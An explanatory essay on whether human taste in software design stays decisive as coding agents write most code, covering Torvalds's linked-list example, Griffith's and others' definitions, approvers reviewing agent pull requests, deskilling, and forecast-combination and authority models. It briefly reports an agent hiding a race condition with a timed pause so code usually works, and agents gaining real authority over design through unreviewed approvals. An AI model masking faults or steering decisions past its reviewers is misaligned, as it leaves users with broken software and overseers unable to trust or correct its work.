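# Human Taste in Software Design as AI Improves, and What Studies of Deskilling Show About Judgement

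## What taste in software design is, and what it would mean for it to control the result

In software engineering, taste is the ability to tell a good design from one that merely works. The word became common in 2026, when AI models were already writing most of the code at some leading companies. Many programmers think judging designs is the work left for people, but they disagree about how long that will last. This raises the questions of whether human judgement can continue to determine what software gets built as the models improve, and whether people keep that judgement once they stop writing code.

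A large program can consist of thousands of text files that many people change at once. A program's architecture is how its large pieces are arranged: which parts exist, what each is responsible for, where the data is stored, and which parts may call which others. A programmer can undo a small choice inside one file in an afternoon, but architectural choices are much harder to undo because later code depends on them.

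A test is a small program that runs the main program on a known input and checks the output. One test might put two items in a shopping basket and confirm that the total is right. Teams run their tests automatically whenever somebody opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of edits that a reviewer accepts or sends back. In many projects the reviewer is a maintainer, who is responsible for the project and decides which changes enter it. The author of a pull request is now often a coding agent, an AI model that plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input. Someone types "let customers pay in instalments", and the agent reads the existing files, edits them, runs the tests, repairs whatever failed and opens a pull request.

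Tests cover only the inputs and conditions that somebody thought to include, and they rarely measure how hard the program will be to read or change later. So two programs can pass the same tests even though one is much better. Suppose two versions of a shop's software both compute sales tax correctly and pass the same tests, but one stores the tax rate in one place and the other repeats it in forty. When the rate changes, the first needs one edit and the second needs forty, and if a programmer misses any of them, some invoices will be wrong. The engineering blog Modern Descartes similarly complains that code written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, works but has needless comments, features and layers, and "rampant conceptual debt".

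### Torvalds's linked list

Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, gave a well-known small example of taste in a 2016 TED interview, which Rosetta Code's *Talk:Singly-linked list/Element removal* (2016) records. The example is about removing an item from a linked list, which stores items in a chain. Each item holds its contents and a link, the address of the next item. A separate variable, the head, holds the address of the first item. To remove an item, the program finds the link or head that holds the item's address and replaces that address with the address of the item after it. In a chain of A, B and C, removing B means replacing the address in A's link with C's address.

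Torvalds began with a version of the sort that universities typically teach, according to *An illustration of good taste in code*, a write-up of the talk. In outline, with plain words in place of the original C:

```
previous = nothing
current = first item
while current is not the target:
    previous = current
    current = the item after current
if previous is nothing:
    head = address of the item after the target
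otherwise:
    link in previous = address of the item after the target
```

The program moves along the chain with two markers, one on the current item and one on the item before it. When it reaches the target, it changes the link in the item before. If the target is A, which has no item before it, the loop stops at once with the trailing marker still empty, and the program has to change the head instead. The program therefore needs the "if" near the end to treat the first item differently from the rest.

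Torvalds's preferred version keeps a single marker, and that marker sits on the cell that holds an address, where the textbook version marks the items themselves:

```
slot = the head
while slot does not hold the target's address:
    slot = the link inside the item that slot points to
contents of slot = address of the item after the target
```

The slot is the head at the start, the link inside A after one step, and the link inside B after two. The head and the links are all memory cells that hold an address, so the last line works on any of them and the "if" is no longer needed. To remove A, the program writes B's address into the head. To remove B, it writes C's address into A's link.

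Both versions always remove the right item and would pass the same tests. Torvalds prefers the shorter one because "a special case goes away and becomes the normal case", as quoted in Changelog's *Linked lists, pointer tricks, and good taste*. Removing the special case eliminates a branch that could contain a mistake or that someone could forget to update later.

Other programmers were less impressed. In a forum thread, *Applying the Linus Torvalds "Good Taste" Coding Requirement*, one commenter said they would not feel comfortable billing a client for an hour spent removing a single instruction. Another complaint was that the trick is hard to generalise because it depends on how C++ handles pointers. Commenters also noticed that neither version checks whether the target is in the list. This is a fair criticism of both, because each loop runs off the end of the list if the target is missing.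 The billing complaint is different because no property of the code can determine what a client should pay for.

### The parts of taste

The forecast part of taste covers how a design will turn out later, such as how hard it will be to change. One forecast is that the shorter version will cause fewer errors over ten years, which somebody could in principle check by waiting and counting the errors. The preference part covers what the people concerned want from the software, such as whether a team would rather have code that a beginner can follow or code free of special cases. No outside fact makes that choice right or wrong. People have to choose their aims before either part applies, including what the software is for and whether to build it at all.

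People who write about taste tend to mean one of these. Terrible Software's *"Good Taste" Is Just Experience* (2026) equates it with pattern recognition built up over years of work, which is mostly skill at forecasting. The software engineer Sean Goedecke sees almost every decision as a trade-off between values such as performance and readability, and identifies taste with the values an engineer ranks highest, which is close to pure preference. Paul Graham, a cofounder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, was talking about aims when he wrote that "the big differentiator is what you choose to make", a remark that appears in Asterisk's *Why We Like Things*. Lemmer-Webber's *But where does taste come from?* (2026) offers a definition that applies to all of them: a sense, from experience and intuition, of whether something is good or bad, which the person may not be able to explain. If that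 is right, taste will be hard to write down as rules and hard for a colleague to check.

In *What Do Engineers Mean When We Say "Taste"?* (Griffith, 2026), published in February, the software architect Dave Griffith tried more deliberately to break the concept into parts. He started from his work in 2004 on IntelliJ IDEA, an application in which programmers write code. He built the feature that detects suspicious code and offers a fix, which grew to hundreds of separate inspections. The code for each inspection was straightforward, but each also took at least half a dozen judgement calls, such as how confident the tool should be before it interrupts someone. Griffith calls the slogan that taste is what matters a tautology, and offers his own division of taste as a first pass.

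He divides taste into three components, according to a summary of *What Do Engineers Mean When We Say "Taste"?* on the site stdlib. Product thinking is building the right thing for the users. System thinking is building it so that it holds up in real use, which includes sensing that the parts are getting tangled before anyone draws a diagram. Quality as calibration is knowing where to be rigorous and where to be scrappy.

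Griffith sorts taste by the subject of the decision. Dividing it into forecasts, preferences and aims instead sorts it by what could show a judgement to be wrong, so the two sets of categories don't match. Product thinking combines a choice of aims with a forecast of what users will need. System thinking is nearly all forecast. Calibration of quality combines a forecast of how long a module will stay in use with a preference about how much risk of failure to accept for an earlier release. The second division is probably more useful for asking whether machines can take over, because anyone can score a person and a model against the outcome of a forecast. With a preference, a model can at best predict what people want, and those people remain the standard for judging the prediction.

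Neither division is clean in practice. In an example from the summary of Griffith's essay, a March deadline rules out the ideal architecture, which then determines which modules may be rough. Forecast and preference mix just as easily. An engineer who says that a design "will be a nightmare to maintain" is both predicting trouble and expressing dislike.

### When judgement is a controlling input

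An engineer can have excellent taste but no effect on the software. A person's judgement is a controlling input if a different judgement would change the result and the person can make that change last.

Suppose an online shop has separate teams for orders, stock and payments, and they must choose between sharing one database and having one each. With a shared database, the software can record a sale and reduce the stock in the same step, so the two figures never disagree. But the payments team can't rearrange its tables without risking breaking the orders team's code. Separate databases let each team change its own storage freely, but they require extra systems to copy data between them, and the copies sometimes disagree. The choice depends partly on a forecast of how often the teams will need to rearrange their data. It also depends on preference, since the shop might rather put up with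 slower releases than with a stock figure that is sometimes a minute out of date. Finally, it depends on the owners' aims, and many of these considerations would change if they planned to let other merchants sell through the site.

Suppose first that an engineer designs the shop's storage and writes the code herself. She chooses separate databases because she expects the teams to rearrange their data often. If she hadn't expected that, the shop would have a shared database. Her choice also lasts unless a manager overrules her, because she writes the code and can rewrite it, so her judgement passes both tests.

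Suppose instead that a coding agent drafts the design and opens a pull request for a shared database, and the engineer reviews it. If she prefers separate databases and sends the request back with that instruction, the result changes. But this requires more of her than writing the design did. She has to notice the architectural decision, which may be inside forty changed files under the title "add payments", and consider an alternative that the agent never proposed. If she would accept either design as long as the tests pass, her judgement has no effect on which one the shop gets.

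Making a change last is harder for her as well. She rejects one pull request, but next month an agent building a sales report may read straight from the payments team's database, and after a dozen such shortcuts the databases are separate in name only. According to a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces on his weblog, a programmer who wanted to change another team's storage layer before agents usually had to read the code and ask that team questions. This slowed such shortcuts and helped maintain a shared understanding of why the system was built the way it was.

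The engineer sees even less when she is the approver. Agents design the storage, write the code, move the customer records and send her a one-page summary with a recommendation. Everything she knows about the choice comes from that page. If the agents had recommended separate databases, she would probably have approved that too, because the page would have been about as persuasive. If so, the result does not depend on her judgement. Even if she objects, she may not change the result, because three teams' code already relies on the shared tables, the launch is on Monday, and her manager can reasonably answer that it is too late. She still has what economists call formal authority, the right to decide, but she has lost much of her real authority, the actual influence over the decision.

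An approver can still control part of a result. If she told the agents at the start that the stock figure must never be wrong, and they would have chosen separate databases under a looser instruction, then her preference controls the design on that point, even if the agents' forecasts determine everything else. A high approval rate does not show whether a person is in control. An approver who accepts 99 pull requests out of 100 may be accepting them without scrutiny, or the 99 may be good. To find out, somebody has to give her a bad design and see whether she rejects it.

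### How much of the work agents do in late 2026

The best-documented company is Anthropic, which makes Claude. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code entering Anthropic's production software in February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. An amended version of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for going public, puts Claude's share of code contributions in September 2026 at over 90%. According to a Chinese financial news item, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), the filing also states that engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as the 2024 average.

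These percentages measure who produced the text. An engineer who dictates every structural decision to Claude and one who approves whatever arrives would both score close to 100%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a more relevant measure, an estimate of how much of the company's research and development Claude leads. The estimate was 26% in August 2026, up from almost nothing in February. Huamani (2026) explains in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that leading means Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision. In about 90% of the work, Claude either leads or does large chunks under close human direction. So in August people still closely directed most of the research, but for about a quarter of it they only made the opening request and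 provided some supervision.

Outsiders cannot easily check such figures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The volume of AI-produced work affects whether anyone can review it properly. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, submitted 22 pull requests on one day and 27 on another, all written by AI. Reviewing 27 pull requests in an eight-hour day would leave just under 18 minutes for each and no time for anything else. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour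 employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have instead turned to building tools that monitor the agents, and hiring managers now give autonomy and judgement more weight relative to technical expertise than they did before.

Anthropic is an extreme case, and most software companies are probably well behind it, but they are moving in a similar direction. On GitHub, where many programmers store and share their projects, the proportion of projects with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, according to a usage study by Anthropic.

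### Losing the skill, never gaining it, and not using it

When agents take over the writing, people also lose the practice that came with it. Deskilling happens when people lose a skill they already had, after a machine takes over the practice that maintained it. The shop's engineer may judge databases well because she spent years repairing bad ones, and after several years of approving summaries she may no longer recognise a bad one. A programmer who joins the shop now and never does those repairs is at risk of what is called failure to acquire, where newcomers never gain a skill because a machine does the work people used to learn it from. Griffith's account of how engineers learn taste makes this worry reasonable. He says they absorb it by working near people who have it, through code reviews and design arguments, and he knows of no course that would replace this.

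Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, including when it is wrong. It can occur without any loss of skill. An engineer who could easily have found the flaw in the shared database may miss it because the summary looked competent and she had 26 others to read that day. Researchers therefore need to test for automation bias and deskilling differently. They can detect deskilling by switching the automation off and measuring unaided performance (how well a person does the task alone), but they can observe automation bias only while the machine is running.

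## What programmers argue about human taste

Many programmers wrote in 2026 about whether human taste will survive coding agents, and most argued from their own experience at work. Some of the disagreement is about what "taste" means, since a few writers switch mid-argument between its forecast part and its preference part.

### Karpathy and the argument from verifiability

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, thought people were exaggerating what AI agents could do, but he changed his mind that winter. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, he wrote that the era of typing code into an editor was over, but that agents still needed human "judgement, taste, oversight" and general direction.

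Karpathy gave his reasons in April at a San Francisco event hosted by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital (*AI Ascent 2026*, 2026). In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), he compares agents to interns who need someone else to take charge of taste. His example was MenuGen, an app he built that turns a photo of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes. Users sign in with a Google account and buy credits through the payment service Stripe. The agent's code matched each purchase to the Google account with the same email address, so anyone who used a different address for Stripe could have paid and received nothing. Karpathy wanted payments tied to a permanent ID for each user.

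It was a good catch, but it hardly needed taste, since a test that signs up with one address and pays with another would expose the fault. His complaints about style have more to do with taste. He finds that agents' code often works but is bloated and repetitive, with awkward abstractions that break easily. He also repeatedly asked models to simplify microGPT, his attempt to fit the training of a small language model into one short file, but they couldn't.

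Karpathy explains this by how labs train the models. He argues that traditional software automates what a programmer can specify, while AI models automate what someone can verify. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a post that Willison (2025) quoted, Karpathy says the model must be able to start over, make a great many attempts, and be rewarded for them. The shop's sales-tax code suits this kind of training, since a computer can restore the files and rerun the tests in seconds. It is harder to train a model to judge whether the tax rate should be in one place or forty, because the difference has no consequences until the rate changes.

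How well models do a task also depends on whether labs care about it. GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5, which Karpathy attributes partly to someone at OpenAI adding a lot of chess data to the training material. He suspects that taste has lagged because training doesn't reward aesthetics, or rewards it poorly.

Other programmers think the obstacle is time. Nedelcu (2026), in *AI Has No Wisdom and Neither Will You*, points out that bad architecture takes months or years to show its effects, whereas reinforcement learning needs an immediately measurable reward. He adds that if anyone could define a measure of maintainable code, programmers would already have built it into linters, which scan code for likely mistakes. deimos28, in *The friction collapse*, similarly writes that design judgement has no fast mechanical check, "only reality itself".

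This is probably the best case for people keeping the forecast part of taste, but slow feedback is a problem for people too. An engineer who changes jobs every two years rarely finds out how her designs aged. But old software projects have detailed records of what people later had to change. A lab could try to train a model to predict those changes, or have agents attempt twenty plausible modifications to a new design and count how many go wrong. Nedelcu could reply that the records leave out much of what an expert learns while repairing a broken system under pressure, and that most of the code available for training is bad. Tests of models can help settle this disagreement.

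Karpathy sees nothing fundamental that would prevent models from improving at taste, and he thinks almost everything can become verifiable to some extent. He suggests that a council of AI judges might give a reasonable score even for writing. In a fuller transcript, *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026), he adds, to laughter, "Everything is automatable".

But a council of judges would verify different things depending on the question. If the judges predict whether the shop's owners will like a design, the owners can still overrule them by disliking it. If they predict how much work the design will take to change, their agreement proves little, since five models could all give a high score to a design that turns out to be hard to change. A lab would have to check the scores against the work that later changes required. If the scores held up, the model could replace the engineer's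 forecast without anyone having automated the owners' preferences.

### Why cheaper code might make taste more valuable

*What Remains of Software Engineering* (Paxton, 2026) divides engineering into taste (determining what is good), judgement (deciding which problems are worth solving and how to formulate them) and execution. Paxton expects coding agents to take over execution completely, but says they need help with judgement and "truly struggle" with taste. He argues on economic grounds that taste and judgement become more valuable as execution gets cheaper. If building a game costs a tenth as much, for example, more people can afford to build one, and having a good idea for a game matters more.

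This argument holds only while good ideas stay scarce. If models could also supply good ideas cheaply, a person's taste would earn less. Paxton leaves that possibility open, answering "Maybe, maybe" when he asks whether AI will one day solve ill-posed problems.

Paxton's advice on reviewing code is also hard to reconcile with the value he places on taste. He thinks reading every line is increasingly a waste of a person's time, and would have agents review the code while someone checks their report. That person would be in much the same position as the shop's approver with her one-page summary.

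His remarks on games contain a better example of something that could stay human. Many keen players hate AI and object when they find AI-made artwork in a game. If they want a person to have made it, a better model won't satisfy them. Paxton thinks business software has no such protection, because customers care only that it works.

Some programmers go further and say that models will never do this part. In a passage on Willison's weblog (2026), David Abram writes that models "don't choose", and that the real work is knowing what should exist and why. He seems to mean choosing aims, since agents make other choices all the time, as the shop's agent did when it picked a shared database. Better forecasts wouldn't by themselves take the choice of aims away from the shop's owners, though the owners could hand it over.

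### Su's comparison with prompt engineering

In *"Taste" Will Not Save You* (2026), Philip Su predicts that nobody will be talking about taste in two years. He compares it with prompt engineering, the skill of wording requests to get useful output from a model. He recalls that two years earlier, journalists were calling this the durable profession of the future. They were right that programmers would write more prompts, but models soon improved enough that the wording needed much less care. Su thinks people are now making the same mistake about taste, the next thing that machines do poorly. He admits that he has been wrong before, in a 1980s school project that predicted humanity would run out of drinking water by 2000.

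The comparison fits only part of what prompt engineers did. Better models made their tricks of phrasing pointless, but prompt engineers also had to know what to ask for. Paxton assumes that an agent can solve any problem he describes accurately and completely, but he still has to describe it. Su's prediction is also an extrapolation. He reasons that because models stopped needing careful prompts, they will stop needing human taste, and this could turn out wrong in the same way as the forecasts he mocks.

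He also objects to the word "taste". Some people, he writes, use it for whatever AI can't do yet. It meant knowing what makes a good user interface until models could design one, and then it meant knowing which apps people want. He compares this to the way some people redefined "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, after machines won at chess and again after they won at Go. Others use "taste" for a quality that only humans could have. With either meaning, people have better taste than AI by definition, so a programmer can't learn anything about her job prospects from the claim that they do. Griffith made much the same complaint when he called the slogan about taste a tautology.

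Defenders of taste can answer this by defining taste in advance. They could claim, for example, that in 2028 experienced engineers will still predict better than any model which of two designs takes more work to change, and that claim could turn out to be false. The preference part of taste avoids this problem because it never depended on what models couldn't do. The shop's owners can want an accurate stock figure whether or not a model could have guessed that they would.

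Su addresses another argument to people who mean something definite by taste, such as the quality Steve Jobs said Bill Gates lacked. He grants that anyone with Jobs's taste will become even more powerful, but he has worked with many product managers who thought they were Steve Jobs, and none were. He suggests that by taste these people mean knowing what will make the masses love a product, and tells readers that they probably don't know this, "At least not better than AI."

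This narrows taste to a forecast of popularity. Su mentions Beanie Babies and the many readers of a book about Pixar who have not made wonderful films. These examples suggest that hits are rare and hard to repeat, but his conclusion also requires comparing a person's predictions with a model's, which he never does. He also says little about a program's internal design. A payments team deciding how readable its code should be isn't trying to please a mass audience, and its members don't need a rare gift to know what they like.

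Su's best reply would be that people often misjudge what they will like. A team may ask for the cleverest design and regret it within a month. A model with data on thousands of such teams might predict the regret better than the team could, and the team might sensibly follow its advice. So models could take over much of the work of applying preferences, though the preferences would still be the team's.

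### Ewerlöf's case for understanding

In *Coding is NOT solved* (2026), Alex Ewerlöf, a veteran developer who builds AI systems, rejects the idea that coding is solved and that engineering is now about taste. Ewerlöf argues that most of the cost of software that runs at scale comes after the code is written, in keeping it reliable, secure and maintainable. When the software fails, somebody has to answer for the damage, and nobody can fine or imprison an AI model. Ewerlöf concludes that because "You cannot be responsible for what you don't understand," the owner has to understand the software.

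How much understanding he demands depends on the risk. He accepts that people needn't read the code of personal tools, prototypes or throwaway scripts whose results they can check directly. He demands more in healthcare and aviation, where a mistake can kill people. The risk also depends on how many people use the software, how quickly someone would notice a fault and how far it could spread.

Ewerlöf makes a practical claim and a moral one. The practical claim is that someone must understand the system to repair it when the AI fails. This forecast would weaken if agents became better than people at repairing their own failures. The moral claim is that a person should be accountable for the harm, and better models don't change that. But people are accountable for things they don't understand. An airline is accountable for its engines even though its directors couldn't rebuild one. Ewerlöf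 could reply that the airline employs mechanics who can, while a company whose code only agents understand employs nobody comparable.

Holding someone accountable doesn't give them control either. The approver at the shop might take the blame when a database fails, even though she had no real chance to change it.

In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, Haldar disputes a similar position, that programmers need to understand enough of what agents write to remain active participants. Simon Willison has shortened this position to "understand to participate". A common reply is that programmers have always relied on layers of code they never read. Few look at the machine instructions a compiler produces from their code, and early programmers distrusted FORTRAN, one of the first compiled languages, for reasons that now look quaint.

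But a compiler is meant to preserve what the programmer wrote, while an agent told to "let customers pay in instalments" has to make dozens of decisions the request left open. Lars Faye makes this objection in *Agentic Coding Is a Trap* (2026), writing that "a higher level of ambiguity is not a higher level of abstraction."

Karpathy is somewhere in between, since he thinks a programmer can safely forget some details but not others. He no longer remembers the names of functions in his mathematical libraries, because agents supply them, but he still wants to know when an operation copies a large block of memory unnecessarily. He likes to quote a line he read online, "You can outsource your thinking, but you can't outsource your understanding."

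### Osmani and Faye on practice

In *Earning taste and judgment*, Addy Osmani (2026) describes taste as compressed experience. He says he got nearly all of his own from thousands of repetitions of routine work, such as fixing bugs and writing boilerplate, the standard code that most programs need. AI agents now do this work, so he thinks junior programmers will have to acquire taste deliberately.

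He borrows an example from Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman of Microsoft. A program has a race condition, meaning that two of its parts run at the same time and the result depends on which finishes first. An AI agent hides the problem by making one part pause briefly. The program then usually works, but it can still fail on a busy day when the other part takes longer than the pause. A senior developer recognises the trick, but a junior developer who skips the review releases the code, which later crashes the site.

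Osmani also worries about the jobs in which juniors used to learn this. He cites figures from the job site Indeed that show postings for junior and standard technology jobs had fallen by 34% since early 2020, compared with 19% for senior and managerial ones. He cautions that part of the fall is a correction for earlier overhiring.

Faye thinks that reviewing code teaches at most half as much as working on it directly, though he has no measurement to support this. Like Osmani, he quotes Anthropic on the "paradox of supervision", in which supervising Claude requires coding skills that overusing it may erode. Ekrem (2026), in *If you stop writing code, you also get worse at reviewing it*, compares the reviewer to someone who reads a book about running and expects to finish an ultramarathon.

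The division of taste helps to explain a tension in Osmani's argument. He says that people learn taste from repetition, but also that lasting careers will consist of the "ungradeable part", which includes choosing what matters and judging the result honestly. Repetition taught him because he could see whether a fix held or the site crashed. If experience can correct a person's judgement about race conditions, a model's judgement about them can also be graded, though perhaps slowly. His claim that nobody can grade taste is more convincing for choosing what matters, but it is less obvious that fixing bugs teaches anyone to do that. The shop's owner may know exactly how much she dreads a wrong stock figure without ever having written code.

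People who agree that taste needs practice still disagree about who is at risk. *Stack Underflow*, in The New Atlantis, argues that engineers with a decade or more of experience have intuitions that are hard to lose, while students who delegate their assignments to Claude are doomed. Its concern is mostly that students won't acquire taste in the first place. Faye also worries about deskilling, and reports that Simon Willison, who has nearly 30 years of experience, no longer has a "firm mental model" of what some of his applications do. But a developer can lose track of an application and still be able to judge designs. Faye describes senior engineers whose coding became rusty after they moved into management but who could still apply their experience to architecture, though he stresses that they had decades of practice first.

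The best reply to Osmani and Faye is that agents may offer a different kind of practice. A junior who builds an application with agents and then can't untangle it has also made a mistake she can learn from, and she might get through five such projects in the time that one used to take. But she has to find out why each project failed, and she won't if she asks another agent to fix it. Nedelcu expects this to be the usual outcome, because people don't learn from mistakes when an agent makes the choices for them.

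Those who think practice matters also propose different remedies. Osmani recommends building something substantial by hand, such as a parser (a program that works out the structure of a text), and keeping a log of agents' mistakes. Faye favours regular periods without AI tools, according to a correction in MPT Solutions' *Agentic Coding Isn't the Trap. Supervising From Your Head Is* (2026). MPT Solutions would rather put the lessons into tests and written records than rely on memory. Such records might protect the software without maintaining anyone's judgement.

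### What practitioners can and can't tell us

Testimony like this is good evidence of how the work has changed, because programmers can report that they read less code than they used to or no longer remember how their own application works. Programmers also suggest hypotheses researchers can test. If Ekrem is right, for example, reviewers who have written no code for a year should miss more faults than equally experienced reviewers who still write it.

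Practitioners can't show whether their judgement improves the software. Karpathy could see the payment fault he prevented in MenuGen, but engineers can't compare most architectural choices with the alternative. When the engineer chooses separate databases, nobody builds a second shop with a shared one, so she never learns how much trouble she avoided or caused. Karpathy also said that by last December he couldn't remember when he had last corrected an agent. Like a high approval rate, that could mean that the code was better or that it was checked less carefully.

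Su complains that nearly everyone believes they have taste, which is another reason not to rely on programmers' opinions of their own judgement. Agreement from other programmers is also weak evidence. Ewerlöf's essay reached second place on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and most of the comments were approving, but they often came from people whose skills he was defending. A better test of judgement would have engineers choose between two designs and then have separate teams build both. A year later, the teams would make the same changes to each version and count the hours and the faults.

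## Theories of when human judgement stops mattering

Suppose somebody ran that experiment many times and learned how far off an engineer's forecasts usually are and how far off a model's are. Even if the model's were closer, ignoring the engineer would often be a mistake, and a formula from 1969 gives the point at which it no longer is. But the formula treats the engineer's skill and her place in the company as fixed, and theories from economics and psychology suggest that working with better machines changes both.

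### Combining two forecasts

Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of airline traffic forecasts and found that the combination could have a lower mean-square error (the average of the squared errors) than either set alone. They weighted each set according to its past errors.

The shop could do the same. The engineer and a model each forecast how many times a year the payments team will need to rearrange its tables, and the team takes a weighted average, with weight w on the engineer and 1 − w on the model. Assume that neither guesses too high or too low on average. Let s_h be the typical size of the human's error, s_m the typical size of the model's, and r the correlation between them. A correlation of 0 means the two errors have no tendency to go together, and a correlation of 1 means they always rise and fall together. The mean-square error of the blend is

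```
w²·s_h² + (1 − w)²·s_m² + 2·w·(1 − w)·r·s_h·s_m
```

The last term is the penalty for making the same mistakes. Some calculus gives the weight that makes the total as small as possible:

```
w = (s_m² − r·s_h·s_m) / (s_h² + s_m² − 2·r·s_h·s_m)
```

If s_h is 1, r is 0.5 and the model is as accurate as the engineer, the formula gives her a weight of (1 − 0.5) / (1 + 1 − 1), or 0.50. If the model's error falls to 0.8, her weight is 0.24 / 0.84, or about 0.29. If it falls to 0.5, the numerator is 0.25 − 0.25, so her weight is zero. The table compares these weights with those for uncorrelated errors.

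| Model's error (engineer's = 1) | Engineer's weight, r = 0.5 | Error of the blend, r = 0.5 | Engineer's weight, r = 0 | Error of the blend, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

An engineer who is less accurate than the model can still help because her errors can cancel some of the model's. Suppose separate databases are worth the trouble only if the payments team will rearrange its tables more than ten times a year. The engineer forecasts 4, and a model whose typical error is 0.8 times hers forecasts 12. The model's forecast alone favours separate databases, but a weighted average that gives hers a weight of 0.29 is about 9.7, which favours a shared one. If the true number turns out to be 9, sharing was the right decision, and the average missed by less than 1, compared with 3 for the model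 and 5 for the engineer.

She would have had less influence if the model had forecast 14, because even a forecast of 0 from her would only have brought the blend down to 10. So on a yes-or-no choice, her judgement can stop being a controlling input well before its weight reaches zero.

The higher the correlation, the sooner the weight on the engineer's judgement reaches zero, which happens when s_m divided by s_h equals r. The model's error has to fall to half of hers at a correlation of 0.5, but only to 10% below hers at 0.9. This works against engineers, because *Combining Forecasts* (2020) warns that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, "and often highly so". Models learned to program partly from the same public code and advice that engineers read. An engineer who reads the agent's summary before forming her own view probably raises the correlation further.

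She can lower it if she has information the model lacks, for example that the owners are about to buy a competitor. But she could type that fact into the agent's instructions. The fact would still affect the design, though her own estimate of what follows from it might add very little.

Weights calculated this way often do worse on new data than a simple average, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. The usual explanation is that a team has to estimate the weights from a limited record of past errors, and the estimates are wrong. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) offers a correction that makes the calculated weights competitive again, but a software team that has made only three big architectural decisions has hardly any record to apply it to.

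Such a team might average the engineer's and the model's judgements. With r at 0.5 and the model's error at 0.8, this gives an error of 0.78, nearly as good as the best possible 0.76. With the model's error at 0.5, it gives 0.66, which is worse than using the model alone. Averaging beats the model alone only when the model's error is above about 0.77. So the puzzle supports giving the engineer equal weight while she and the model are close, but not once the model is much more accurate. Weather forecasters, who have long adjusted the output of computer models by hand, are a real example of people in this position.

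The formula can't be applied to the preference part of taste, because every error in it is a distance from a true value. When the shop's owners say they want the stock figure to be right at all times, there is no independent value to compare their wish with. The formula does apply to predictions of what they will want in a year, since the owners can get that wrong too.

### Why an approver who knows less approves

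The formula assumes somebody collects and weighs both forecasts. An approver with a one-page summary may have no forecast of her own. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why she will usually approve, even if she is careful and has every right to refuse.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate face at least three possible projects that look identical until somebody investigates. Each can put effort into investigating, and more effort makes them likelier to learn what every project is worth. Neither wants to pick blindly, because for each of them at least one project would be a disaster. The subordinate proposes the project he likes best, which isn't always the one the superior would choose. Congruence is how closely their interests match.

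Suppose the best design for the approver is worth 100 to her, and the one the coding agent prefers is worth 80 to her on average. If she has learned nothing about the designs herself, approving gets her 80, refusing gets her nothing, and picking a different design at random risks disaster. So she approves, knowing that she would have rejected some of these designs if she had understood them. This gives the agent the real authority, even though she formally makes the decision.

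The better the agent is, the less she gains by investigating. Suppose the agent finds a worthwhile design 90% of the time, and that design is worth 80 to her. Without checking, she can expect 0.9 × 80, or 72. Full knowledge would raise that to 100, a gain of 28. Now suppose the agent improves until it succeeds 99% of the time and its choice is worth 95 to her. She can expect about 94 without checking, so full knowledge gains her only 6. If a proper review takes time worth 10 to her, she will review the original agent's work but accept the improved agent's without review.

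Two other results in the paper fit software teams well: a superior with more subordinates learns less about each one's proposals, and a superior in a hurry investigates less. Both apply to an engineer with 27 pull requests to review before a Monday launch. Together, these results predict that agents will gain real authority over design without anybody deciding to give it to them, and will gain it fastest on the tasks they do well.

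Some of the theory applies poorly to coding agents. In the theory, human subordinates work harder when their boss overrules them less, and they prefer certain projects for the perks or career prospects. A coding agent has no career, but its choices can still differ from the approver's, for instance if its training rewarded passing tests and the approver cares about how easy the code will be to change next year.

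However, an approver can refuse to sign until the agent proves its case. Aghion and Tirole concede in a footnote that an uninformed superior's formal authority is "entirely ineffective" only because of how they set up the payoffs. If one of the plausible projects would lose her money, and she can verify what the subordinate shows her, she can withhold approval until he rules that project out. The shop's approver could likewise demand evidence that no design under consideration will lose customer records.

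But once the subordinate has ruled out the harmful project, she goes back to approving whichever of the others he proposes. She can use this power to block a design that fails, but not to exercise taste by choosing a good design over one that merely works.

She could also let the agents go ahead, then step in later if needed. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation, in which the superior overrules a project only when the loss from it exceeds the cost of reversing it. Reversing a software design tends to take more work as more code comes to depend on it, so she will put up with larger flaws over time. Her best chance to shape the design is probably at the start. Aghion and Tirole note that a superior might increase congruence through recruitment, training or rules, and clear instructions to an agent would do something similar for the preference part of taste.

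### What judgement is worth when prediction is cheap

So far this section has treated the model as the engineer's competitor, but the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) argue in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* that better predictions can make a person's judgement more valuable. They divide a decision into prediction, which gives the probability of each outcome, and judgement, which gives the value of its consequences. Prediction in this sense is close to the forecast part of taste, and judgement is close to the preference part.

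Suppose a model predicts that separate databases would save the shop $12,000 a year in engineers' time but cause 50 sales of items that are out of stock. If the owners would pay $100 to avoid each such sale, separate databases are the better choice. If they hate letting customers down and would pay $300, avoiding the 50 sales is worth $15,000 to them, and the shared database is better. The owners can't learn from a better prediction how much they would pay, but they had little use for that figure until somebody could predict the 50 sales.

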